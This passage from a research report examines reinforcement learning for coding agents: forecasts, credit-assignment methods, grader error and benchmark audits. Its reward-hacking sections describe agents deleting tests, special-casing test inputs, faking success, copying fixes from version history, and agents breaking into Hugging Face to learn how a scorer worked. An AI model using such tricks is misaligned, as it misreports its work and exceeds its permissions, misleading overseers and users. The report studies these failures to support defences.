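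Greenblatt considered several reasons why this time might be different. Companies might have started to improve their environments only recently, but the effort has to come from other work, so total progress changes little unless that work was much less useful. Companies might also be about to stop botching their largest training runs, but he expected them to keep making mistakes as they moved to ever larger systems. He estimated that even a fourfold gain in effective computing power would be worth only about half a year of progress.

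A third possibility was that OpenAI had found a much better way to check answers, which might have explained its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt thought this could help with qualities like clean code, but he guessed it would add less than three months of progress in agentic software engineering. Google DeepMind had done about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same advance.

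AI models may start building environments for their successors. Greenblatt expected this to help gradually, since models would assist human builders long before they could replace them. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a new class of good environments, and that it would be about three years before models could do such work reliably. One commenter on the Redwood Research post asked why he did not give this possibility more weight, since it could make AI progress self-reinforcing.

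Other commenters questioned the costs. One asked whether a job that takes a month needs an environment that runs for a month, which would be extremely expensive. Greenblatt had estimated $10 to $1,000 of computing per difficult task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to a dollar each. Another commenter thought this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, because training would involve about 100 updates of about 100 rollouts each. The commenter seems to be counting the rollouts in a whole training run, which are normally spread over many tasks. Greenblatt's price per rollout is easier to doubt than the number of rollouts, since a rollout that uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million costs $7.50.

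Greenblatt's expectation of steady progress has not held up well, at least at Anthropic. METR investigated the company's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

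This does not show that better environments caused the acceleration. AI models may have helped build the environments, but they may also have helped with everything else. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had withheld exactly what was driving the speedup, partly to keep others from copying it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the speedup came from environments.

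However, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the same kind of trend, points out that if scaling reinforcement learning caused the recent growth, that growth may last only as long as companies can keep scaling it, "probably not much more than another year".

### Forecasts for an automated coder

The August 2026 forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, includes a simple calculation of when an automated coder will arrive. Let *u* be the speedup that AI gives to coding, so that *u* − 1 is the gain over working without it. If the gain doubles every *d* months, the time until the speedup reaches *U* is

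d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo puts the speedup at 2 today and 20 at the milestone, so the gain (the speedup minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. At his doubling time of 5 months, that takes about 21 months and puts the milestone in May 2028. With his lower bound of 1.04 for today's speedup and the same doubling time, it takes about 44 months, which moves the date to spring 2030.

AI Futures Project got similar dates when it forecast from company revenue and from METR's time horizons. Another check compared real progress with the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland moved his own forecast later, partly because the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. He doubted the supply premise in areas where synthetic data is hard to rely on, and guessed that data would cause some delay there.

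After METR's November report, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such an AI would have to do the coding that research requires, so it should arrive no earlier than an automated coder. The table also includes the forecast from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and a more cautious one from Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

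| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
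| November 2026 | Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The November forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have put too much trust in benchmarks. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implied.

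None of these forecasters assumes that environments alone will be enough. Their dates also allow for new algorithms, more computing power and AI help with research, so an automated coder in 2028 would not show that the learning methods of 2025 were enough. The August and November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Laboratories paused some reinforcement learning in 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

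## Whether reinforcement learning works on long software tasks

Reinforcement learning works on software tasks of about a hundred turns, and several groups have published the details. The learning premise requires it to work on much longer tasks, for which there is little public evidence. There is good reason to expect trouble on those tasks, because successes become rarer as tasks get longer, and each success gives less indication of which actions mattered.

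### Two results from 2025

In the experiment by Golubev and colleagues, fine-tuning brought a 72-billion-parameter model to 20% on SWE-bench Verified, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 39%. Most of that gain came in a stage that limited the model's context (the text it can take in at once) to 65,000 tokens, after which the model scored 35.7%. The next stage doubled the context and the turn limit and used harder tasks. It added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but produced no clear gain on two sets of problems kept out of the training data. The score went from 36.5% to 35.0% on one set and from 31.2% to 31.7% on the other.

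Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained a coding agent without fine-tuning it first. The developers started with Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, and gave it 4,500 tasks, scoring each attempt 1 or 0 at the end. After 200 updates, its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%. The training took six days on 64 H100 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours, which is little compute by the standards of large AI companies. The developers also noticed that the agent had started to consider unusual inputs and run a project's existing tests, although the reward did not explicitly score either habit.

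The same team also started from four models fine-tuned on recordings of Claude, but none improved in 100 rounds of training. Training on two other collections of tasks helped little, often because the model failed every attempt at a task. An unsuitable starting model or set of tasks could therefore stop the algorithm from working.

### Why length hurts

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, never repairs a mistake, and fails the task if it makes one. Its chance of finishing a task of *T* steps is 0.99 to the power *T*, which is 37% for 100 steps and 0.66% for 500. A group of 64 rollouts of the 500-step task has about a 34% chance of containing at least one success. For a 1,000-step task, that chance falls to about 0.3%, so nearly every group consists entirely of failures and the model learns nothing from it.

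Error recovery makes a large difference here. If the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage.

| Steps that do lasting damage | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.66% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

Software makes it easier to recover from mistakes, because compilers and tests expose many of them within seconds. Others, such as a poor choice of database layout, stay hidden for a long time, and repairs take extra steps. Still, the table gives reason for optimism about training. A model can practise on tasks short enough that it sometimes succeeds, and a tenfold cut in its rate of lasting errors lets it handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

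The calculation treats failures as random, but real failures often recur on the same tasks. Golubev and colleagues' final model solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified per attempt. If it had the same independent chance on every task, it would solve 99% of them within ten attempts, but it solved 58%. About two thirds of its failed attempts were therefore on tasks that it failed all ten times. DeepSWE shows the same pattern, with 42% solved per attempt and 71% within 16. On many tasks, the models seem to lack some skill or idea that trying again doesn't supply.

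Length also makes credit assignment harder, because standard GRPO reinforces the useless actions in a successful rollout as much as the useful ones. This error partly averages out over many rollouts, since useless actions appear about as often in failures as in successes. But the more actions a rollout contains, the more rollouts it takes to distinguish the useful ones.

Lucky successes make the problem worse, because training can reinforce pointless edits along with useful ones. Together AI's agent sometimes fixed a bug in its first ten steps but kept working and changed unrelated files. If the tests still passed, training reinforced those changes too, and the developers found that such habits could build up until performance collapsed. They therefore ignored every rollout that ran out of time, steps or context, so that the agent could earn a reward only if it submitted its work.

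Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding rollouts that run too long. In their experiment, the agent in these rollouts was often stuck repeating itself. If they are discarded, the agent never gets penalised for looping and may do it more often. Rewarding accidental successes is also a problem, so a sensible compromise might be to withhold credit for those while still counting the loops as failures.

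### Going back to where it went wrong

After a group of failures, *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) resumes a failed attempt from an earlier point instead of starting new attempts from scratch. Each new attempt would repeat the setup and exploration, and might repeat the mistake as well.

After every turn, their software saves the virtual machine's disk together with the conversation so far. If it restored only the conversation from twenty turns earlier, the agent would find edits and installed packages that it had no record of making.

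During training, each task gets eight attempts, two of which start from scratch. If both fail, the model reads them along with the grader's feedback, such as which tests failed. Three continuations then branch from each failed attempt, with the model picking promising points to return to and writing the first new action for each continuation. Continuations that pass get an advantage of 1 and those that fail get 0. The first success also earns credit for the earlier turns it inherited. If either original attempt passes, the continuations get no such help and the software compares all eight scores in the usual way. The training text leaves out the diagnosis of what went wrong, so the model has to learn to make the correction without it.

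Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 open model, and tested it on three benchmarks of long tasks. One benchmark, DeepSWE, is unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name. The model scored 13.9 points higher on average when trained with SPROUT than with standard GRPO, and each update took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77.

Standard GRPO left Qwen3.8-27B's average score across the three benchmarks almost unchanged, at 49.8% before training and 49.1% after, because the model gained on one benchmark and lost on the other two. With SPROUT, it averaged 63.0%. Standard GRPO had added 19 points to weaker models in 2025. It didn't help overall here, possibly because Qwen3.8-27B had already learned most of what it could learn from easy successes.

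SPROUT's gain over the original model was uneven. On the DeepSWE benchmark it was 3.5 points, or four tasks out of 113. That could easily be noise, since the paper reports two single-attempt scores for another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the same benchmark, and they also differ by four tasks (42.5% and 46.0%).

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method, but only when using it to search for solutions with GPT-5.6 Luna, so the paper doesn't establish which parts helped the trained model. The full search solved 85.8% of the DeepSWE benchmark. It solved 49.6% without the suggested first action, and 53.1% when the reviewer saw only pass or fail. Returning to a saved point therefore helped little by itself. Most of the benefit came from knowing what had gone wrong, which an agent at work would not learn from a hidden test suite.

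Learning from each failure before trying again worked better. Eight continuations launched together solved 76.1% of the tasks, while eight rounds of one continuation each solved 91.2% and used about 30% fewer tokens. However, each round has to wait for the one before to finish.

### Rewarding progress along the way

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses credit assignment by scoring individual turns. For a bug fix, software computes a progress score from the share of relevant files the agent has seen and the share of failing tests that now pass, minus a penalty if any test that used to pass now fails. Each turn's reward is the change in this score.

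In a task with two relevant files and four failing tests, the paper's weights give 0.025 for opening one of the files and 0.1 for an edit that fixes two of the tests. An edit that breaks 10 of 100 working tests loses 0.03. Earlier turns get some of the credit for later progress, so the action three turns before the successful edit gets about 0.015 for it. The software adds these amounts to the ordinary advantage, which can range from −1 to 1, so the final result usually still matters most.

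Scoring an agent on changes in its progress also prevents two ways of gaming the reward. The agent gets no reward for rereading a file, and if it breaks a test and then repairs it, it only regains the reward it lost.

Running the tests after every edit would normally slow training. Cui and colleagues copy each edit into a second sandbox and run the tests there while the agent keeps working. This added about two seconds to rollouts that spent an average of five and a half minutes generating text.

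The model solved 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 58.2% after standard GRPO and 63.8% after SWE-MILE. Removing all the progress rewards lowered the SWE-MILE score to 59.4%. Removing only the test results lowered it by 3.1 points, only the credit for earlier turns by 2.4, and only the file tracking by 1.8. Making the progress rewards too large also lowered performance, perhaps because it discouraged exploration.

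*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's judgment instead. One model writes a rubric for each task, covering which files should change, what kind of edit is needed and how many steps are reasonable. Another model scores the finished rollout against the rubric, from 0 to 1. The reward formula keeps every pass above every failure, so the score only affects the ranking within each group. The paper calls this a process reward, but the whole rollout gets a single score, so it doesn't identify which turn was the mistake.

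Rubric scoring does allow the model to learn from a group in which every attempt failed. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can turn slight differences in rubric scores into large advantages, as in the earlier example of wordy answers. Training then reinforces a tidy failure as strongly as it would a success, so a poor rubric could do real harm.

Rubrics added 2.7 points to a 4-billion-parameter model's score and 2.4 points to a 30-billion-parameter model's, compared with rewards from tests alone. Test rewards alone had lowered the smaller model's score from 37.8% to 36.2%.

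| Method | Benchmark | Before | Pass/fail reward only | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| SPROUT | DeepSWE benchmark | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| SPROUT | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| SWE-MILE | SWE-bench Verified | 53.6% | 58.2% | 63.8% |
| SWE-MILE | SWE-bench Pro | 30.8% | 33.9% | 39.3% |
| SWE-MILE | NL2Repo-Bench | 25.7% | 28.0% | 33.1% |
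| SWE-MILE | Doc2Repo | 48.4% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| SWE-TRACE, 4B model | SWE-bench Verified | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| SWE-TRACE, 30B model | SWE-bench Verified | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

The new method does better in every row, but researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. The best check comes from Cui and colleagues, who ran SWE-TRACE's method on their own model as a competitor to their own method. It beat standard GRPO by 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, close to the gains Han and colleagues had reported.

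All three methods work best when a lot is known about the task. SPROUT needs information about what failed, SWE-MILE needs a list of relevant files and tests that can pass one at a time, and SWE-TRACE needs a believable rubric. A bug fix from an open-source project comes with most of this, but a vague customer request doesn't, so the methods are weakest on the parts of the job that are already hardest to grade.

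The tasks are also still short. NL2Repo-Bench requires the agent to build an entire repository and allows 500 turns, but Cui and colleagues' model averaged 107 turns before training and 90 after. Rollouts in one of their training runs averaged 47 turns and took about six minutes. The agents that ported Bun to Rust did far more work, but in many smaller pieces under Sumner's direction, so the port is weak evidence about training on a single long task.

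### What more computing power buys

The most careful study of how these gains grow with computing power concerns mathematics problems, with some code, and no tools. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare training recipes. They found that the pass rate *R* follows an S-shaped curve as computing power *C* grows:

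R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, the best recipe had a *B* of about 2. With that value, the model makes 90% of its possible gain at three times *M* and 99% at ten times *M*. Computing power beyond that adds almost nothing to the pass rate.

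In the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 chip-hours, and it closely matched results from the next 50,000. They also found that some recipes have higher ceilings than others, and that a recipe that looks better early on can end up worse. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the computing power.

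The ceiling applies to a fixed model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. This fits the argument for scaling environments. If more computing power spent on old tasks stops helping, a company needs new tasks or a better model to keep improving. But Khatri and colleagues didn't measure how much new tasks raise the ceiling, and they left multi-turn training to future work.

The curve also may not predict performance as well in other settings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside a simpler curve in which performance rises by the same amount with each doubling of computing power. How well the curves predicted later performance depended on the training data and the subject of the test.

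Cheng and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new methods or mostly makes it use some existing methods more often. After training on mathematics, their models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that the models had stopped using some approaches that occasionally worked. The average number of distinct approaches in 16 answers to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

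Favouring methods that already work is valuable in itself for an agent doing long tasks, because a small gain in reliability per step makes a large difference over 500 steps. It won't be enough for tasks that a model fails every time, but Golubev and colleagues' results on those are encouraging. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that their model solved within ten attempts rose from 43% after fine-tuning to 58% after reinforcement learning.

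### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford is much less optimistic about computing power. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more training with the gains from letting the finished model think for longer. He estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

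Such increases were feasible at first because companies started from so little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computing power used for its pretraining. A 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times as much computing power as the pretraining did. In a summary of his argument from October 2025, Ord adds that most of the gains come from helping models make good use of longer reasoning, which customers have to pay for every time they use the model.

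The coding experiments only partly fit this. Cui and colleagues' model wrote about 47,000 tokens per task before training. Standard GRPO reduced that to 29,000 and SWE-MILE to 26,000, while scores rose. Together AI's agent gained at most two points from a context longer than 32,000 tokens. At least at this scale, some of the improvement came from wasting fewer tokens. But the number of turns did not fall in the same way (standard GRPO raised it from 80 to 114). These experiments also used far less computing power than OpenAI's.

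Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If so, high running costs may be a problem mainly for the newest models. But falling prices don't address Ord's other point, that each further gain needs a much larger increase in training.

A related argument is that a model can learn little from a score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and that much only when passing and failing are equally likely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that difficult tasks can take more than a million tokens per attempt, so the model gets less than one bit per million tokens. It concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining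 does.

Longer rollouts make this worse because they take more compute and succeed less often. At the 0.66% success rate of the 500-step example, a result carries only about 0.06 bits on average. But the number of bits is a poor measure of their value. Learning that a repair worked may be far more useful to a coding agent than predicting another million words of web text. A constant disadvantage, however large, also raises the compute needed for all progress without making returns shrink any faster. The better lesson is that feedback during a task is useful. Cui and colleagues' second sandbox ran the tests about four times per rollout, which gave the model several informative results for little more compute than one.

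### Slow rollouts and stale data

Long tasks also strain the computing infrastructure. Each update of Together AI's agent needed 512 rollouts, each in its own container (an isolated copy of the project and its software). With several experiments running, thousands of containers overloaded and crashed the program that managed them. The team had to spread the work over a cluster with more than 1,000 processor cores. To save time, it also stopped the tests after 5 minutes instead of the official 30, so a correct but slow solution could score zero.

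Standard GRPO took 3.77 hours per update in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so 200 updates would take a month. SPROUT would cut that to 19 days. It saves time partly by forbidding background processes, so that everything worth saving is on the disk. That restriction is reasonable for fixing bugs in a library, but an engineer often has to start a server and watch how it behaves. Work that changes data on someone else's computers would be even harder to rewind.

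The simplest kind of training waits for every attempt to finish before it updates the model, so one slow attempt can leave chips idle. Khatri and colleagues got better results by generating attempts continuously and sending each new version of the model to the machines while they were still generating. This makes some of the data stale, because parts of an attempt come from older versions of the model. The training software can correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the new version with its probability under the version that generated it. In their experiments, training worked best when it was allowed to get at most eight updates ahead of generation.

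If the same limit held for coding agents and updates came every two hours, rollouts could last about 16 hours. A week-long task would require less frequent updates or a training method that works with older data.

The correction is also easily upset, because it relies on the exact probabilities with which the model chose its words. Partway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the program that generated their rollouts, and the new version silently excluded unlikely words. Scores rose at first, fell after 5 to 10 rounds, and recovered once the researchers restored the old behaviour. Khatri and colleagues found that small rounding differences between the programs for generating and training could do lasting damage. In one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

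Context length is a harder limit for a whole job. After SWE-MILE training, Cui and colleagues' model wrote about 316 tokens per turn. At that rate, 1,000 turns would produce 316,000 tokens, which exceeds the model's 256,000-token context even without the output of its commands. An agent that works for weeks has to discard most of what it has seen and keep notes on the rest.

Han and colleagues' agent keeps exact copies of the steps that seem most important, since a summary might lose a filename or an error message. They ran ablations on the demonstrations, the rewards and the search method, but not on this memory. Choosing what to remember is also a credit assignment problem. If an agent discards a detail on Monday and needs it on Friday, a failed test at the end of the week is very weak evidence that discarding the detail was the mistake.

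## Whether the whole job can be graded

The grading premise requires a way to score every important part of the job. Bug fixes and other well-specified tasks are the easiest to score, although even their graders make a surprising number of mistakes. Work is hardest to score when its problems take months to appear.

### From tests to consequences

Tests are a good way to grade work with a definite right answer, such as a bug fix, a fully specified feature or a port like Bun's. Tests cost little to run and usually finish in seconds or minutes.

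Other work can be graded by a measurement, such as a program's speed, its memory use or the time an agent takes to end a simulated outage. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, treats cloud operations this way, with a cluster of small services as the environment and the outcome of the incident as the score. Designing the score can take a lot of work, though. Google trained AlphaChip to lay out computer chips using a score that combined wire length, congestion and density. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025), the engineers needed extensive experiments to decide how much each should count.

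A model with a rubric can score work that has no single right answer. It could judge whether a code review found the real problem, or whether a change follows the project's conventions.

When a customer makes a vague request, such as "better reports", only the customer can say whether the result is better. Once an agent has turned the request into a precise specification, tests can check whether the program meets it, but they can't check whether the specification matches what the customer wanted.

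Early design mistakes may not show up until much later. An agent might identify customers by their email addresses, which works until customers change them, and by then every part of the system depends on the choice. Tests written in the first week are unlikely to catch this, though an experienced reviewer might.

Different aspects of maintainability fall under different levels. Automatic tools find unused variables, and a model can spot confusing names. An experienced colleague can guess whether the design will be easy to change, but the real test is how hard later changes turn out to be.

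| Grader | Suitable work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Bug fixes, specified features, ports | Gaps and needless requirements |
| Measured performance | Speed, running cost, recovery from outages | Easy to do well only on the measured cases |
| Rubric or model judge | Code reviews, explanations, project conventions | Rewards work that merely looks good |
| People | Vague requests, part of maintainability | Slow and inconsistent |
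| Consequences months later | Early design decisions, the rest of maintainability | Late, with many possible causes |

Erdil and colleagues accept that the lower rows matter. They write that unless someone can grade the work in those rows, nobody can know whether an AI is an independent engineer or just a tool that saves engineers time.

### What grader errors do to training

A grader can give credit to bad work (a false positive) or deny it to good work (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these errors do to GRPO. Let *a* be the share of bad attempts that pass and *b* the share of good attempts that fail, and define

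J = 1 − a − b

On average, a good attempt's advantage is then J/σ higher than a bad one's, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If J is positive, good attempts become more common. If it is zero, the model doesn't improve, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. A grader that passes 20% of bad attempts and fails 30% of good ones has a J of 0.5, so a model can still learn from it. When the researchers added random errors to the scores given to Python programs, accuracy rose or fell as the formula predicts.

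As long as J is positive, the theory predicts that grading errors slow learning without lowering the final result. False negatives slow the last stage most. Cutting the share of bad attempts tenfold eventually takes about 3.2 times as much training if the grader makes only false positives, and ten times as much if it also fails some good attempts.

Experiments support the claim that random errors do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers flipped test results at random during training. Models tolerated error rates up to 15% with little loss, according to Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). But real tests repeat their mistakes. If they miss a bug once, they miss it in every attempt, so the error never averages out.

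### Six exploits and three solutions

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task. Three solve it honestly, six pass by exploiting the grader, and 55 fail. The nine passes all score 1, so the mean is 9/64, or about 0.141, and the standard deviation is about 0.348. Each pass gets an advantage of about +2.5, honest or not, so two thirds of the attempts that training reinforces are exploits.

| Grader | Each honest solution | Each exploit | Each ordinary failure |
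|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +4.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Passes exploits | +2.5 | +2.5 | −0.4 |
| Passes exploits, fails honest solutions | −0.3 | +3.1 | −0.3 |
| Fails everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exploits also reduce what the model learns from the honest solutions, whose advantage falls from 4.5 to 2.5. In the third row, the tests also reject correct work, perhaps because they require a function name that the task never mentions, so training discourages the honest solutions and reinforces only the exploits. In the last row, the grader catches the exploits but still rejects the honest solutions, so the model learns nothing and the task looks impossibly hard.

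Rad and colleagues' formula assumes that bad attempts pass at random. But a working exploit passes every time, so the grader can't distinguish it from a solution. The formula therefore makes the second row look safer than it is, giving a J of about 0.9 because only 6 of the 61 bad attempts pass.

The same theory predicts that when several approaches all earn the reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the rest. If the six exploits all use one trick and the three solutions all use one method, the trick should displace the method. A real model also learns from thousands of other tasks, so the outcome depends heavily on how many of them the trick works on. Skill at reading code helps on nearly all of them, unlike a trick that only gets past one faulty test. The dangerous exploits are those that work across tasks, such as finding the answer in the project's version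 history.

### Training on weak tests

Zhang tested the effect of weak tests directly, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 250 short Python tasks. One version of the model trained on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, and the rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons. But on new tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points. The wrong programs were ordinary mistakes the model had already been making, and they did not become more common during training.

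This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but the programs were short, the models were small and training lasted only 400 updates. An agent with a command line has many more ways to get a reward it has not earned. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat in a toy environment also cheated on ordinary programming problems. After reinforcement learning, 41% of the worst model's passing solutions were confirmed to be cheating.

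### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the remaining problems, since models often solve them.

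In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required particular details of the original solution. One task was to make a Python tool read type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation` that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. For example, one code change had fixed three bugs, but the description included only one of them.

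Narrow tests favour a model that remembers the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which helped it guess a parameter that the tests required.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing its 731 public tasks. Software flagged 286 as suspicious. Investigator agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests.

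The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If the engineers were right that only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, those models must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may have been correct solutions, but the engineers thought the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests weak enough to accept incomplete work.

These are benchmarks, which usually get more scrutiny than training tasks. Developers build many training tasks the same way, from past code changes and their tests, so those tasks probably have similar flaws.

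### Reward hacking

Models often find flaws in a grader that its designers never considered. Dylan Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was rewarded for placing a red block high above a blue one. The software measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down.

Coding agents can delete the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs, or make the program exit early and report success, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). They can also look for the official fix, which may still be in the copied repository.

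*Maco-RL* (2026) describes several cases of agents finding existing solutions during training and testing. One agent used a version-control command to display the official fix. Another copied the missing code from a folder of built files, and a third found it in a parallel copy of the source. The developers removed the leftover copies and the revealing history, and protected the test files. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from version histories.

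Agents can also look for answers outside the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR later concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked.

One defence is to look for exploits before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) had an agent attack its environments and repaired them until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit. The agent found many exploits that had not been seen during training, but a stronger agent may find more. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) asked two models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One patch skipped the fix only when the test functions were running.

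Those attackers could see the tests and part of the correct solution, so the rates show how much cheating the tests allow. Ordinary agents cheat much less. Among 873 successful attempts from a public training set, Rajan's model reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. Among 1,344 passing patches from the top models on the DeepSWE benchmark, they confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. Both figures are probably too low. Reinforcement learning also rewards an agent for behaving more like Rajan's attackers, so a grader that works well on ordinary attempts may become less reliable as training continues.

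Barber and Denain's interviewees said that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, although it was still the top concern about environment quality.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Code can pass fair tests without cheating and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, covering 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They decided whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

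The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for instance, would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem. The scores of successive models also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly with the maintainers than with the tests, but that result was much weaker and depended on which models METR included.

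The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. But training does little to reinforce acceptable code, even in a model that can write it, if a patch that half-follows the project's conventions gets the same score as a clean one.

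The maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only 1 of 27 tasks. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's first audit, but OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and a patch can be wrong even when the task's tests are flawed.

### Hidden tests and model judges

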